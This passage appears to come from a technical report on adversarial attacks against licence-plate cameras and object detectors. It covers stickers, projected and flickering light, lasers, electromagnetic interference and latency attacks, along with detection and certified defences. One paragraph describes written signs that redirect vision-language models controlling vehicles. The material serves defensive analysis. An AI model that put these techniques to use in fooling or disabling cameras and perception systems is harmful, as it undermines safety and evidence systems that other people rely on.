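Random ovals achieved about half the effect of the computed ones. Plain film hid far more signs, but it also stopped the detector from finding nearly everything else, so an attacker who wants a car to keep driving normally has a reason to prefer the computed sticker. A plate camera has one main kind of object to find, so the sticker's only advantage over plain film there is that the picture looks normal for longer. The sticker hides a class of object, so at best it would hide plates in general and not one chosen number. Its tints would also turn to shades of grey in an infrared picture.

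In *Adversarial Camera Patch*, Tiliwalidi, Hui and colleagues report that a later lens sticker still worked when they made it as narrow and transparent as their limits allowed. It too targets general object detectors.

### Projected and flickering light

A projector can put a pattern on an object without touching it. It can only add light, so it works best on a pale surface in dim surroundings. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, projected a pattern, photographed it, adjusted it and repeated the cycle, so that each adjustment took account of the real colours and lighting. Their earlier patterns had reduced average detector confidence from 0.97 to 0.66 when inserted digitally, but only to 0.90 when printed.

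They demonstrated the projector outdoors on a parked car and a stop sign. The method assumes a stationary target, but a fast car's plate may be readable for only half a second. A plate also reflects much of the light back towards the projector, so less reaches a camera elsewhere. In *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations*, Khan, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested simpler patches of light and shadow on traffic-sign classifiers. The most resistant networks contained a spatial transformer, which realigns the image before classifying it.

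Many camera sensors use a rolling shutter, which exposes the rows of a picture one after another, rather than a global shutter, which exposes every pixel at once. *Invisible Perturbations* (2020) explains that a rolling shutter allows a higher frame rate because the camera can read out some rows while exposing others. An attacker can exploit the row-by-row exposure with a flickering lamp. The rows exposed while the lamp is on come out brighter, so the picture has horizontal stripes. A person sees a steady light because the flicker is too fast for the eye to follow.

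*Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes GhostStripe, an attack that uses this effect. The researchers lit a stop sign with LEDs and drove a real car towards it at about 10 km/h, with the camera between 32 and 10 metres away. A rangefinder tracked the car so that the stripes would stay on the sign as it grew in the picture.

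The basic version made the classifier misread 81.5 per cent of frames on average, but the attacker couldn't choose the result. A second version made it report the attacker's chosen sign in 83.2 per cent of frames, but the attacker had to clip a sensor to the camera's power wire to learn when each frame began. Black-box versions did almost as well, at 73.4 and 82.4 per cent. Random stripes almost never worked, and the attack would need much brighter LEDs in strong sunlight.

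The attack's success depended on exposure time. In laboratory tests, the version in which the attacker chooses the result failed completely at 1/250 of a second, but worked over the whole range of distances at 1/750 of a second or shorter. Plate cameras need fast shutters, which favour this attack.

The small size of a plate helps the defender, though. GhostStripe's camera starts a new row every 30 microseconds, so a one-millisecond exposure spreads each stripe's edge over about 33 rows. A 30-inch stop sign fills about 190 rows of that camera's picture at 16 metres, but a plate 50 rows high barely has room for one edge. The stripe would also cross all the characters at once. The attack therefore seems much more likely to disrupt a reading than to impersonate another plate, but this needs testing on real plates. An infrared-only camera would hardly register visible LEDs.

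*Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes GhostBuster, a software defence that detects the stripes and restores the sign's natural appearance. Restoration would be risky for plates. There are only a few dozen common sign designs, but almost any correctly formatted string is a plausible plate, so the software could produce a clean picture of the wrong character. Rejecting the striped frame and reading another would be safer.

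### Lasers and infrared glare

A laser aimed into the lens can colour a band of rows in the same way. *They See Me Rollin'* (2021) tested this on two cameras. Guo and colleagues report that some of its stripe patterns, laid over captured images, made detectors miss up to 75 per cent of objects. *Rolling Colors* attacked traffic-light recognition instead, with an average success rate of 28.4 per cent. In that study, an attacker could keep the laser on a camera moving at 20 km/h.

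Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *L-HAWK*, combined a laser with a printed patch 60 centimetres square. The patch is harmless until the coloured band crosses it, which lets the attacker choose which car to affect. With the laser 50 metres from a car moving at 5 km/h, the attack succeeded 91.9 per cent of the time on average. That figure covers hiding real objects and creating false ones, and it counts only the best 50 consecutive frames out of about 300. Making one object look like another reached 68.7 per cent by the same measure. The rates at higher speeds, over all usable frames, are more informative:

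| Car's speed | Object hidden | False object created | Object changed into another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 100% | 85.3% | 69.3% |
| 30 km/h | 92.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| 50 km/h | 84.0% | 52.0% | 32.0% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to the difficulty of aiming at a faster car. An attacker targeting a camera on a pole can avoid that difficulty by putting the laser on a tripod. But he still needs the patch in view, and in stationary tests it had almost no effect more than 12 metres from the camera. The patch's average success rate in the slow driving test was between 31 and 58 per cent against detectors other than the one used to compute it. Three existing patch detectors recognised the activated patch at least 99 per cent of the time, though Liu and colleagues consider them too demanding for real-time systems.

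An attack with infrared glare doesn't need a pattern. A bright source pointed at the camera drives the pixels around it to their maximum value, so they record no detail, and scattering inside the lens spreads the glare. Automatic exposure may then darken the rest of the picture, including the plate. Guo and colleagues cite an attack that used infrared light to create magenta areas in a camera's picture. Another attack used an infrared laser on a traffic sign and worked only on cameras without an infrared-blocking filter. A plate camera can't use such a filter at night because the filter would block the light from the camera's own lamp.

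The camera has a timing advantage because its lamp can stay off except during exposures. With 30 half-millisecond exposures a second, the lamp is on for 1.5 per cent of the time, and during each flash it can be about 67 times as bright as a steady lamp with the same average power. But the attacker's source shines straight into the lens, while the camera's light must travel to the plate and back. Neither of the infrared attacks that Guo and colleagues cite targeted plates, so they don't show which effect would be stronger.

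### Electromagnetic interference

An image sensor produces small voltages, which a converter turns into numbers. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026), which simulates an attack on object tracking, describes how radio interference can corrupt this conversion or the link that carries the raw data to the image processor. A short burst corrupts only the rows in transit, so the image shows stripes. Most colour sensors measure one colour at each pixel and estimate the others from neighbouring pixels, so a corrupted value also produces false colours.

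In *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) produced rainbow-like bands in this way and report that the bands caused significant errors in object detectors. In *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection*, Zhang and Yang (2024) had already linked the noise and missing picture content to wrong detections. A monochrome infrared sensor would presumably show grey stripes instead, but these could still cross a plate.

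The interference enters before the picture is digitised, so a checksum or signature added afterwards would certify the corrupted version. The field weakens with distance, so the danger to a camera on a pole depends on how close the attacker can get, and neither abstract gives a range. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) says that sensors still lacked an effective defence. It adds that the effects vary with the equipment and surroundings, so a detector needs testing on more than one type of sensor.

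### Detecting a covered or moved camera

The usual way to detect tampering is to compare the current picture with a reference from when the camera was working. A covered lens produces few sharp edges, so the software can measure the differences between neighbouring pixels as well as the average brightness. *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions* (Ma, Yan and Wu, 2026) describes a detector built from these two measurements. It updates the reference only with pictures that don't trigger an alarm, because otherwise a bag left over the lens would eventually count as normal. On an ordinary PC processor it took about 0.8 milliseconds per frame at 1,280 by 720 pixels, a small part of the 33-millisecond latency budget.

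The researchers added faults to video clips and counted the clips that triggered an alarm:

| Clip | Ma and colleagues' detector | Simple frame comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Lens covered | 93.8% | 98.8% |
| Scene abruptly replaced | 48.8% | 100% |
| Camera turned or shifted | 3.8% | 96.3% |
| Change of lighting (false alarm) | 10.0% | 100% |
| Nothing wrong (false alarm) | 3.8% | 31.3% |

The simple comparison finds nearly every fault, but it also flags every change of lighting as a fault. Ma and colleagues' detector raises few false alarms but is no more likely to flag a turned camera than a normal one, because a shifted view of the same street has similar brightness and detail. Matching landmarks between the two pictures can reveal the shift, but a basic version that caught every sampled move also raised alarms on half of the normal clips.

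On an independent set of videos, the detector found only 2.8 per cent of tampered frames from one camera and raised false alarms on 4.9 per cent of normal frames. It wasn't designed to catch most of the faults in that set. A neural network trained on the same camera found 89 per cent of tampered frames from later days at the same false-alarm rate. On a second camera, no setting detected anything while keeping false alarms below 5 per cent. An operator with thousands of cameras would probably have to calibrate each one.

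Attarha, Shanmugi and Förster (2026), in *Camera Tampering Detection for Outdoor IoT Systems*, collected 3,600 still images over ten days. Their rule-based method compares each image with eight references taken in different light and weather. It detected 90.7 per cent of tampered images, but its precision implies false alarms on about 58 of 600 normal ones. At that rate, a check every five minutes would produce about 28 false alarms a day. The rules flag a rotation only if it exceeds 50 degrees, far more than a plate camera can tolerate. A neural network reached 99.75 per cent accuracy, but it needed thousands of training images from that installation, and Attarha and colleagues say that repositioning the camera would mean collecting a new set.

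Weather, darkness and traffic can look like tampering. Fog and snow remove edges from the picture, as a cover over the lens does. At dusk, the camera changes its filter and switches on its lamp, which can alter the whole picture at once. Headlights overexpose part of the view, and a lorry close to the lens hides the background. Ma and colleagues' detector briefly ignores scene changes after a sudden jump in brightness. When they removed this rule, false alarms on clips with rapid brightness changes rose from 21.7 to 76.7 per cent. However, the detector may miss a real change during the pause. A plate camera should run these checks on its pictures of the wider scene, because its infrared plate pictures are nearly black even when the camera is working properly.

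The detector raised no false alarms in 9.09 hours of normal video, but a trial that short is only long enough to rule out rates above about 0.33 an hour with 95 per cent confidence. The true rate could still be nearly eight false alarms a day on each camera.

An accelerometer can detect that someone has tilted the camera up, down or sideways without comparing pictures, because it measures the direction of gravity relative to the camera. Averaging its readings over several seconds removes most of the shaking from wind and lorries. Turning the camera around a vertical pole doesn't change the direction it measures, so detecting that requires a gyroscope, a compass or a landmark in the picture.

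Traffic counts can reveal a failure whatever its cause. If cars arrive independently at an average rate λ, the probability of seeing none for a time t is e^(−λt). At the stolen Flock camera's average of one vehicle every 26 seconds, three minutes without a car would happen by chance about once in a thousand such periods. With six cars an hour at night, it takes 69 minutes without a car to reach the same confidence. Road closures and traffic lights break the assumption about how cars arrive, so the system should compare the count with the usual figure for that hour and with neighbouring cameras. Counting plate reads per detected vehicle also reveals blur, because the camera may keep detecting cars after it can no longer read their plates.

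The most direct check is a small reflective sign with known characters, fixed within the camera's view. If the camera can't read it, something is wrong with the lens, lamp, sensor or software. Fog will also make the check fail, but then the camera probably can't read passing plates either. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Attarha and colleagues tested movement sensors, traffic counts or signs of this kind, so operators would have to measure the false alarms on their own roads.

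### Filters, shutters and second cameras

Physical protection can stop some of these attacks before the software has to deal with them.

| Measure | Helps against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that passes only the lamp's infrared | Visible lasers, projectors and LEDs | No colour, so the vehicle's colour needs another sensor; some loss of light |
| Hood | Glare from the side, rain | Cheap, but can collect snow and webs |
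| Global shutter | Stripes from flicker and pulsed lasers | More expensive sensor, often with a lower frame rate |
| Metal case and shielded cables | Electromagnetic interference | Weight, and an antenna outside the case |
| High, rigid mounting | Paint, stickers and turning | Dearer installation and cleaning, steeper view of the plate |
| Second overlapping camera | Most attacks on a single camera | Nearly twice the equipment, power and data |

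The infrared filter can't block light of the same wavelength as the lamp. A hood gives little protection against lasers. In Liu and colleagues' stationary tests, the attack's success rate averaged at least 71 per cent at angles up to 30 degrees from the lens axis and fell to 35.2 per cent at 45 degrees. The hood would therefore mainly block light from directions where the attack is already weak, and it can't block light from somebody standing in the camera's view.

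With a global shutter, flicker brightens or darkens the whole frame instead of drawing stripes. Guo et al. and Liu et al. also suggest exposing the rows in random order, which would scatter the stripes. This suits plate cameras badly because the characters on a moving plate would break up. On GhostStripe's camera, a sensor working from top to bottom captures a plate 50 rows high in about 2.5 milliseconds, during which a car at 100 km/h moves seven centimetres. In random order, the plate's rows would come from the full 33 milliseconds of the frame, during which the car moves 0.9 metres.

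A second camera with a different lens, exposure and position makes a system harder to fool with the same light, if the system compares the two results. Guo and colleagues note that Baidu's self-driving software gives its telephoto camera priority for traffic lights and uses a wide-angle camera as the backup, so an attacker can concentrate on the telephoto camera. A plate-reading system would have the same weakness if it used the second camera only when the first returned no text, because a confident wrong read would never trigger the comparison.

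## Inputs that overload the camera or corrupt its records

A camera with a clear view can still miss a car if its processor is overloaded. A latency attack causes this with a pattern that makes the software do far more work than usual, so results arrive too late or not at all. Another kind of attack relies on the camera reading text correctly and targets the software that later stores or acts on the text.

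### The cost of removing duplicates

A plate detector usually proposes several overlapping boxes for the same plate, and many detectors remove the duplicates with non-maximum suppression. The software discards boxes with low confidence, sorts the rest by confidence and keeps the top one. It then deletes every box that overlaps the kept one by more than a set amount, typically an intersection over union of 0.45, and repeats this with the remaining boxes.

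In the worst case no box overlaps another enough for deletion, and the software has to compare every possible pair. With n candidates, that means n(n − 1)/2 comparisons:

- 100 candidates: 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950
- 10,000 candidates: 10,000 × 9,999 ÷ 2 = 49,995,000, or about 50 million

A hundred times as many candidates therefore need about 10,000 times as many comparisons. *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea of slowing a detector this way. The paper describes the worst case as factorial, which would grow much faster, but adding up the comparisons in each round gives the quadratic formula above.

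Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Overload*, timed the removal of duplicate boxes on an Nvidia Jetson NX, a small computer for edge devices. The time barely changed up to a certain number of candidate boxes, because fixed overheads dominated, and then grew with the square of the number. Whether the boxes overlapped changed the time by at most a factor of about two, so an attacker can ignore their positions and raise the scores of boxes that the software would normally discard. Random noise doesn't achieve this, and in Shapira and colleagues' tests, random patterns slightly reduced the time spent on removing duplicates.

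### Measured slowdowns

Phantom Sponges applies the same computed pattern to every frame. It increased processing time by 45 per cent while the detector still found 77 per cent of the original objects, which makes the attack harder to notice. The slowdown was considerably larger in a separate video test, where the frame rate fell from about 40 to 16 per second. Stronger settings made the attack easier to notice, and with 19,200 candidates the detector found only 18 per cent of the original objects.

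Overload drops the requirement to preserve those objects. Chen and colleagues ran it against the detector YOLOv5s on four processors:

| Processor | Normal time per image | Time under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson NX | 23 ms | 230 ms |
| Nvidia 1080 Ti | 11 ms | 62 ms |
| Nvidia A10 | 14 ms | 52 ms |
| Nvidia A100 | 16 ms | 54 ms |

A camera that takes 230 milliseconds per frame would process two frames of a car travelling at 100 km/h instead of about 16. The Jetson still averaged 81 milliseconds when only a quarter of the images contained a pattern.

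Both attacks were digital and white-box. Muller, Song and colleagues used projected light instead, in *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception*. A survey by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, reports that this attack increased the number of detected objects by 506 per cent on average and caused delays of up to 8.1 seconds. The targets were vehicle perception systems. Daylight and moving cars hamper a projector aimed at a road, as they do in other attacks that use projected patterns.

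*Latency NMS Attacks*, a later retest of four published attacks by Monteuuis and colleagues, casts doubt on how much these attacks matter in practice. It found that they did not transfer to other models. According to the survey, the universal patterns failed even when moved from one set of driving pictures to another. The retest concluded that an attack could not produce enough candidates to exceed a limit of 100 to 500 milliseconds if a graphics processor removed the duplicates. Without one, YOLOv5 could take two seconds, while the newer YOLOv8, which passes on fewer candidates, stayed below half a second.

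That conclusion came from timing artificial sets of boxes on each device, not from running every attack on every device. It also seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' 230 milliseconds, which exceeds the lower limit. Differences in hardware and settings may explain this. A plate camera's 33 milliseconds per frame is a stricter limit than either, although the camera can still work if it loses some frames.

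A plate detector that uses a small input image should be much harder to slow, though it would miss distant plates. Neither study measured this advantage. The number of boxes a YOLO detector can propose grows with the area of its input image. A layout with 8,400 possible boxes at 640 by 640 pixels has 3,024 at fast-alpr's 384 by 384. The worst case is then 4.6 million comparisons between boxes, against 318 million for the 25,200 boxes that YOLOv5 could propose in Chen and colleagues' tests.

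The plate reader model may be the easier target, because it has to run on every box that remains after duplicate removal. If a read took 2 milliseconds, 300 false plates would occupy the reader for 600 milliseconds. Limiting the detector's final output to ten boxes would cut this to 20 milliseconds. In the retest, a limit of ten reduced the number of remaining boxes from 152–300 to 6–8. But the software applied the limit after removing duplicates, so it protected the later stages without making duplicate removal faster.

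### Detectors that skip the step

Some newer detectors don't need duplicate removal. YOLOv10 and YOLO26 are trained to give one high-scoring box per object, and RT-DETR produces a fixed set of 300 predictions. Their computing time doesn't depend on what is in the picture, so false objects can't slow the detectors themselves.

The extra objects can still slow the tracker, which links detections from one frame to the next. A plate camera needs a similar step to know which reads belong to the same car. The tracker compares every new detection with every object already being followed, and it keeps false objects in memory for a while in case they reappear. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a Jetson AGX Orin, a more powerful board than Chen and colleagues' NX. The detectors' running time stayed within 1 per cent of normal. The table shows the combined slowdown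 of detector and tracker, with the share of frames that missed a 33-millisecond deadline in brackets. The weak pattern changed each colour value by at most 8 of 255 levels, and the strong one by up to 32.

| Detector and tracker | Weak pattern | Strong pattern |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 with ByteTrack | 1.47× (0%) | 6.90× (62%) |
| YOLOv10 with OC-SORT | 2.11× (0%) | 13.54× (100%) |
| YOLO26 with ByteTrack | 1.18× (0%) | 3.10× (0%) |
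| RT-DETR with ByteTrack | 1.09× (0%) | 1.90× (26%) |

Only the strong pattern did practical harm with these trackers. To use it, an attacker must know the model and alter the pixels between the sensor and the detector, and somebody with that much control of a plate camera has simpler ways to stop it.

If a camera handles easy images itself and sends uncertain ones to a server, an attacker could make it send nearly all of them. The survey describes DeepSloth, an attack of this kind on a network split between a small device and the cloud. In one test it forced 96 per cent of inputs to the cloud and raised the average delay from 0.5 to about 11 milliseconds. In another it forced 99.97 per cent to the cloud and raised the delay from 7.4 to about 11 milliseconds. On a plate camera, the extra mobile data would probably matter more than the delay. Trying to drain a solar-powered camera's battery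 by making the network do more calculations seems less likely to work, since one study cited in the survey found at most about 3 per cent more energy use on image classifiers.

### Overload without an attacker

Ordinary traffic can also exhaust a device. The stolen Flock camera's storage filled up without any reported attack. Its storage errors averaged roughly one for every 59 images, or every two vehicles, though they may have come in bursts. TechSpot also mentions tens of thousands of related errors.

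There is no evidence that the detector's false crops of stickers and other graphics filled the storage, and Blaze Media reports the two problems separately. But each false crop takes up some storage and transmission time, so an object that regularly fools the detector would add to the load, whether or not somebody placed it there.

A broken network connection could do more damage. At the illustrative rate of 76 gigabytes of images a day, a camera that kept every image while offline would fill 64 gigabytes of storage in about 20 hours.

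### Text that later software trusts

The text read from a plate is untrusted input, but the software that receives it may treat it as safe. The classic risk is SQL injection. If a program builds a database command by joining pieces of text, a string containing the right punctuation can become part of the command. Sending the command and the text to the database separately prevents this with almost no loss of speed.

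A dedicated plate reader makes such an attack very difficult because it chooses each character from a short list of letters and digits, so it can't output a quotation mark or semicolon unless the list contains one. General text-recognition software and models that describe a vehicle in free text don't have this restriction. The well-known photograph of a car with a database command taped across its front is a joke and doesn't show that the command ever reached a database.

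A valid plate can also cause software errors. Joseph Tartaro, a security researcher who registered the California plate NULL, said in 2019 that he had received more than $12,000 in other people's fines, apparently because a company that processed tickets had used the word to mark records with no plate. His account concerns billing records rather than a camera attack, but it illustrates a design error that a format check won't catch, because NULL was a legal plate. The remedy is to use a separate field to record that a plate is missing.

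The risk is less settled for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They process the operator's question and any words in the picture in the same network, with no firm boundary between instructions and text to be read, so a notice on a car might change the answer. In *CHAI*, Burbano and colleagues (2025) showed that misleading written signs could redirect models controlling drones and vehicles, including a real robotic vehicle. Those models were choosing actions, so the results don't show how often such signs would work against plate reading. CIAplates' success against Qwen3-VL doesn't show this either, because that attack altered the plate's appearance and used no written instructions.

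These models can also become slow, because they generate answers piece by piece and longer answers take more time. The survey includes attacks in which an image makes the model produce a much longer answer than normal. For example, at a rate of 20 pieces of text a second, a ten-piece answer takes half a second and a 1,000-piece answer takes 50 seconds. A limit on answer length prevents such delays.

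### Limits on work, storage and text

Most of the available defences set a limit somewhere, and each limit discards something that an operator might have wanted.

| Defence | Main cost |
|---|---|
| Cap on candidates before duplicate removal | False boxes with higher scores can push out the real plate |
| Deadline for each frame | An unfinished frame yields no read |
| Short queue of waiting frames | Busy traffic can lose frames too |
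| Newest frame first | A car that has just left the view may go unread |
| Storage quotas | Older images disappear sooner, including possible evidence |
| Watchdog, a timer that restarts a stalled device | No reads during the restart, and an attacker may trigger it repeatedly |
| Strict plate formats | Some foreign, old and personalised plates fail the check |
| Output restricted to fixed fields | No free description of the vehicle, and a false plate can still fit the field |

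The cap on candidate boxes is the most useful measure against latency attacks. In *Can't Slow me Down*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) object that the cap is hard to set, because a high one lets false objects through and a low one rejects real objects in busy scenes. This is less of a problem for a plate camera covering one or two lanes. A cap of 200 would allow many boxes for each plate while limiting the work to 19,900 comparisons.

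The tracker needs its own limit on how many detections it accepts per frame. Gu and colleagues found that, with YOLO26 and the weak pattern, a limit of ten reduced TrackFlood's slowdown from 1.17 to 1.10 times and kept 95 per cent of normal detections. A limit of five reduced the slowdown to 1.03 times but kept only 67 per cent. False objects can still accumulate across frames, so the tracker should also delete them quickly.

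Wang and colleagues prefer to train the detector on attacked images. On a Jetson Orin NX, this restored the frame rate from 13 to 43 per second. But it also reduced YOLOv5s's accuracy score on ordinary driving scenes from 50.7 to 34.6. For a plate camera, the protection isn't worth that loss of accuracy unless latency attacks become common.

Deadlines and queue limits work best together. At 230 milliseconds per frame, a Jetson NX receiving 30 frames a second falls behind by nearly 26 frames every second. A ten-second attack leaves a backlog of about 257 frames, or 1.6 gigabytes of uncompressed high-definition video, which the device needs another 19 seconds to clear at normal speed. Limiting the queue to five frames avoids this backlog. Chen and colleagues warn that a deadline needs adjusting for each type of hardware, and that a timeout in the middle of a batch can discard the remaining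 images. Processing frames one at a time avoids losing those images.

Processing the newest frame first keeps alerts current, but a car carrying an attack pattern could then make the camera miss the car ahead of it. Keeping one good frame of each vehicle for later processing reduces that risk and needs little memory.

Storage quotas should reserve space for the text of plate reads so that images can't use it up. A day's reads take up less than two megabytes, so one reserved gigabyte would last well over a year. A watchdog should check that the camera is completing frames, because a program can keep passing health checks after it has stopped doing useful work. A one-minute restart would make the camera miss two or three vehicles on average, and more at rush hour.

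Format checks catch most random text. Current British plates have two letters, two digits and three more letters, which allows at most 1.19 billion combinations out of 78 billion strings of seven letters and digits, so a random string would pass about 1.5 per cent of the time. The software should mark reads that fail the check as uncertain instead of deleting them, so that genuine foreign plates aren't lost. A string that passes may still have come from a sticker, so any alert should include the camera image.

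## Defences against misreading within the time available

At 30 frames a second, a plate camera has 33 milliseconds for each frame, and ordinary detection and reading use part of that. Some defences against computed patterns fit in the remaining time, but those with the strongest guarantees take many times longer. Most of the evidence comes from photographs of people, road signs and everyday objects, so it is uncertain how well the results apply to plates.

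### Training on altered plates

Adversarial training adds attacked images, labelled with the correct answers, to the model's training data. It is an obvious first defence for a small camera because the finished network is the same size as before, so it takes no longer to process a frame.

An early study of plate characters shows both the value and the limits of training a network on marked images. Shrestha, Khakurel and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial sample generation and training using geometric masks*, cut 1,057 character images out of photographs of Nepalese embossed plates. Their network recognised 99.5 per cent of the characters in its validation set. They then digitally added lines or spots to the images, searching for marks that made the network fail, and accuracy on these altered images was 24 per cent. After retraining on an equal mixture of normal images and images with random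 marks, the network recognised 99.7 per cent of the images that had been altered to make it fail.

The researchers concluded that such systems could become almost completely resilient, but another of their tests contradicts this. The 99.7 per cent applies to marks chosen to fool the old network. When they searched for new marks that would fool the retrained one, many still worked:

| Type of mark | Success against the original network | Success against the retrained network |
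|---|---|---|
| Horizontal line | 75.6% | 56.1% |
| Vertical line | 75.9% | 22.0% |
| Round spot | 76.1% | 63.4% |

Even the lowest of these rates is a problem on a whole plate, because one wrong character is enough to cause disruption. If each of seven characters had an independent 22 per cent chance of being vulnerable, an attacker could find at least one vulnerable character on 82 per cent of plates. However, the search allowed horizontal lines to cover up to half the height of a character. A mark that large can make a character ambiguous to a person too, so no training could reduce the attack's success rate to zero.

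In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026), researchers computed patches against the detector YOLOv10, trained it to resist them, and then computed new patches against the retrained detector, repeating the process over several rounds. Detectors from later rounds performed better than earlier ones, but when attacked again they recovered only part of their normal performance. A manufacturer should therefore expect to repeat the training as new patterns appear.

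The training can also reduce normal accuracy. The detector that Wang and colleagues trained to resist latency attacks lost nearly a third of its accuracy score on ordinary driving scenes. A plate camera might lose less if its training images contained only realistic mud, shadows, rims and light spots, but its maker would have to measure this.

### Cleaning the picture and removing patches

The simplest cleaning step for a plate camera may be to remove everything outside the plate, including a printed rim such as SPAR. Software could find the plate's four corners, straighten the plate and black out its surroundings before reading it. This wouldn't remove marks on the plate itself, and an attacker could try to mislead the software that finds the corners. Kalidasu and Ganapathy suggest cleaning the image by compressing and then sharpening it, but they didn't test this.

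Many adversarial patterns depend on fine detail, which compression removes. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) describes a cleaning method that separates an image into coarse and fine components. On a desktop graphics card, its fast version slowed a detector by 3.6 per cent and raised average precision by 23.45 points under one patch attack. Average precision is a combined measure of missed and false detections. A fuller version added another 9.09 points but made detection 2.5 times slower. An older method based on JPEG compression slowed the detector by 25.3 per cent.

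If those ratios also held on small computers, detection and reading on the Qualcomm chip would take 3.3 milliseconds with the fast version and 8 with the full one. The full version would take about 68 milliseconds on a Raspberry Pi 5, twice the time available. Cleaning could also make distant plates harder to read, because plate characters have thin strokes, and it might do little against SPAR's large shapes.

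Other defences try to find and remove the patch. *PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) divides the image into small blocks and measures how strongly each is related to its neighbours. Adversarial patches produce unusual values, so the software replaces the most unusual blocks with simplified versions. In a test on a Jetson Orin, a patch reduced the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet-50 from 79.6 to 3.0 per cent, and PatchBlock restored it to 68.0 per cent.

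The times are much less encouraging for a plate camera:

| Device | Small image for classification | Larger image for person detection |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin | about 0.20 s | 0.76–0.78 s |
| Jetson Orin Nano | about 0.32 s | 1.35–1.38 s |

Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe the overhead as minimal because PatchBlock runs on the main processor while the graphics processor runs the model. But frames have to pass through both stages, so the slower one limits the rate. At 0.20 seconds per image, the camera could clean five frames a second instead of 30. Two other patch-removal methods, ODDR and Jedi, took 0.43 and 1.13 seconds, compared with 0.32 for PatchBlock. Cleaning only the plate crop would probably take less time, but the software might mistake the characters for a patch, because a plate is also a small, high-contrast area that looks unlike its surroundings.

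Removing a patch can damage the object underneath, so finding the patch doesn't guarantee a correct result. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared defences on 11 detectors. NAPGuard was best at finding patches, but NutNet was best at stopping attacks. For a plate camera, the useful measure is the share of plates read correctly after cleaning, not the share of patches found.

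Feature-norm clipping takes less computation and limits how strongly any part of the image can affect the network. At each position, an inner layer produces a list of numbers called a feature vector, and a patch often works by making these vectors very long. Clipping sets a maximum length. If the maximum is 10 and a vector has a length of 40, the software multiplies each number in the vector by 0.25. In Chattopadhyay and colleagues' comparison, accuracy under the same attack was 59.6 per cent with clipping and 68.7 per cent with PatchBlock.

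Clipping should take little time because it requires only a simple calculation on each vector, though the comparison doesn't include a timing. Kalidasu and Ganapathy expect it to stop simple attacks like SPAR. But they think the best rims imitate the features of real characters, in which case the vectors needn't be unusually large and clipping could miss them.

### Why adaptive attacks matter

Many defence papers report how much accuracy a defence restores against a patch computed for an undefended model. An attacker who knows about the defence can account for it when computing the patch. If the software looks for unusual blocks, the attacker can search for a pattern that misleads the plate reader without looking unusual, or, if the software blurs the image, for one that still works after blurring.

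This is why many published defences have performed worse in later tests. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, write that adaptive attacks routinely break defences that rely only on experiments. Shrestha and colleagues' second test used an adaptive attack, which raised the attackers' success rate from an apparent 0.3 per cent to between 22 and 63 per cent. Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume that the attacker knows their defence and admit that an adaptive attack might weaken it, but they report results only for existing attacks.

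A failed adaptive attack is also weak evidence that a defence works, because the tester may not have tried hard enough. Some defences stop the usual calculation from showing how to change the pattern effectively, although effective patterns still exist. An attacker may find these by computing the pattern on a similar model without the defence. A buyer should ask what the testers knew about the defence, how they adapted the attack to it and how long they searched.

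### Defences with a proof

A certified defence avoids this problem because its proof covers any pattern the attacker could put in a patch of the stated size. PatchCleanser, the best-known example, hides parts of the image and compares the results:

1. The software makes several copies of the image, for example 36, each with a blank square called a mask in a different place. The masks overlap enough that at least one completely hides any patch up to the stated size.
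2. The model classifies every copy. If all the answers agree, the software returns that answer.
3. If they disagree, the software adds a second mask, in every position, to each copy that gave a minority answer. If one of these answers stays the same under every second mask, the software returns it. Otherwise, it returns the majority answer.

The proof applies to images that the model classifies correctly under every pair of masks when no patch is present. If an attacker then adds a patch, one of the first masks hides it completely, so the model classifies that copy correctly and still does so under any second mask. A copy that the model misclassifies fails the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and the model then gives the correct answer.

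At 5 milliseconds per copy, the first round takes 36 × 5 = 180 milliseconds, more than five times the 33 milliseconds available. Each minority answer can add 35 new copies, or another 175 milliseconds. The 36 masks give 666 single masks and pairs, and testing them all would take 3.3 seconds, by which time a car at 100 km/h would have left the camera's view.

One way to reduce the work is to limit the network's receptive field, the area of the image that affects each feature. A patch p pixels wide can affect at most (p + r − 1)/s features in each direction, rounded up, where r is the width of the receptive field and s is the spacing between neighbouring fields. With a 32-pixel patch, a 17-pixel field and a spacing of 8 pixels, the limit is 48/8 = 6, so the patch can corrupt at most 36 of the several hundred features in an ordinary image. However, each feature contains less information, which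 reduces accuracy on images without a patch.

*PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) combines the two approaches. The early layers have small receptive fields and run once. The software then masks features instead of pixels, so it repeats only the later layers. The researchers tested several versions on a workstation graphics card, using everyday images and a square patch covering 2 per cent of the picture. The times per image are one second divided by the number of images processed per second.

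| Defence | Normal accuracy | Certified accuracy | Average time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 0% | 5.2 ms |
| PatchGuard, an earlier fast defence | 54.6% | 26.0% | 5.6 ms |
| PatchCURE, fastest version | 78.3% | 44.2% | 5.3 ms |
| PatchCURE, intermediate version | 80.0% | 46.7% | 17 ms |
| PatchCleanser, faster version | 82.0% | 55.1% | 80 ms |
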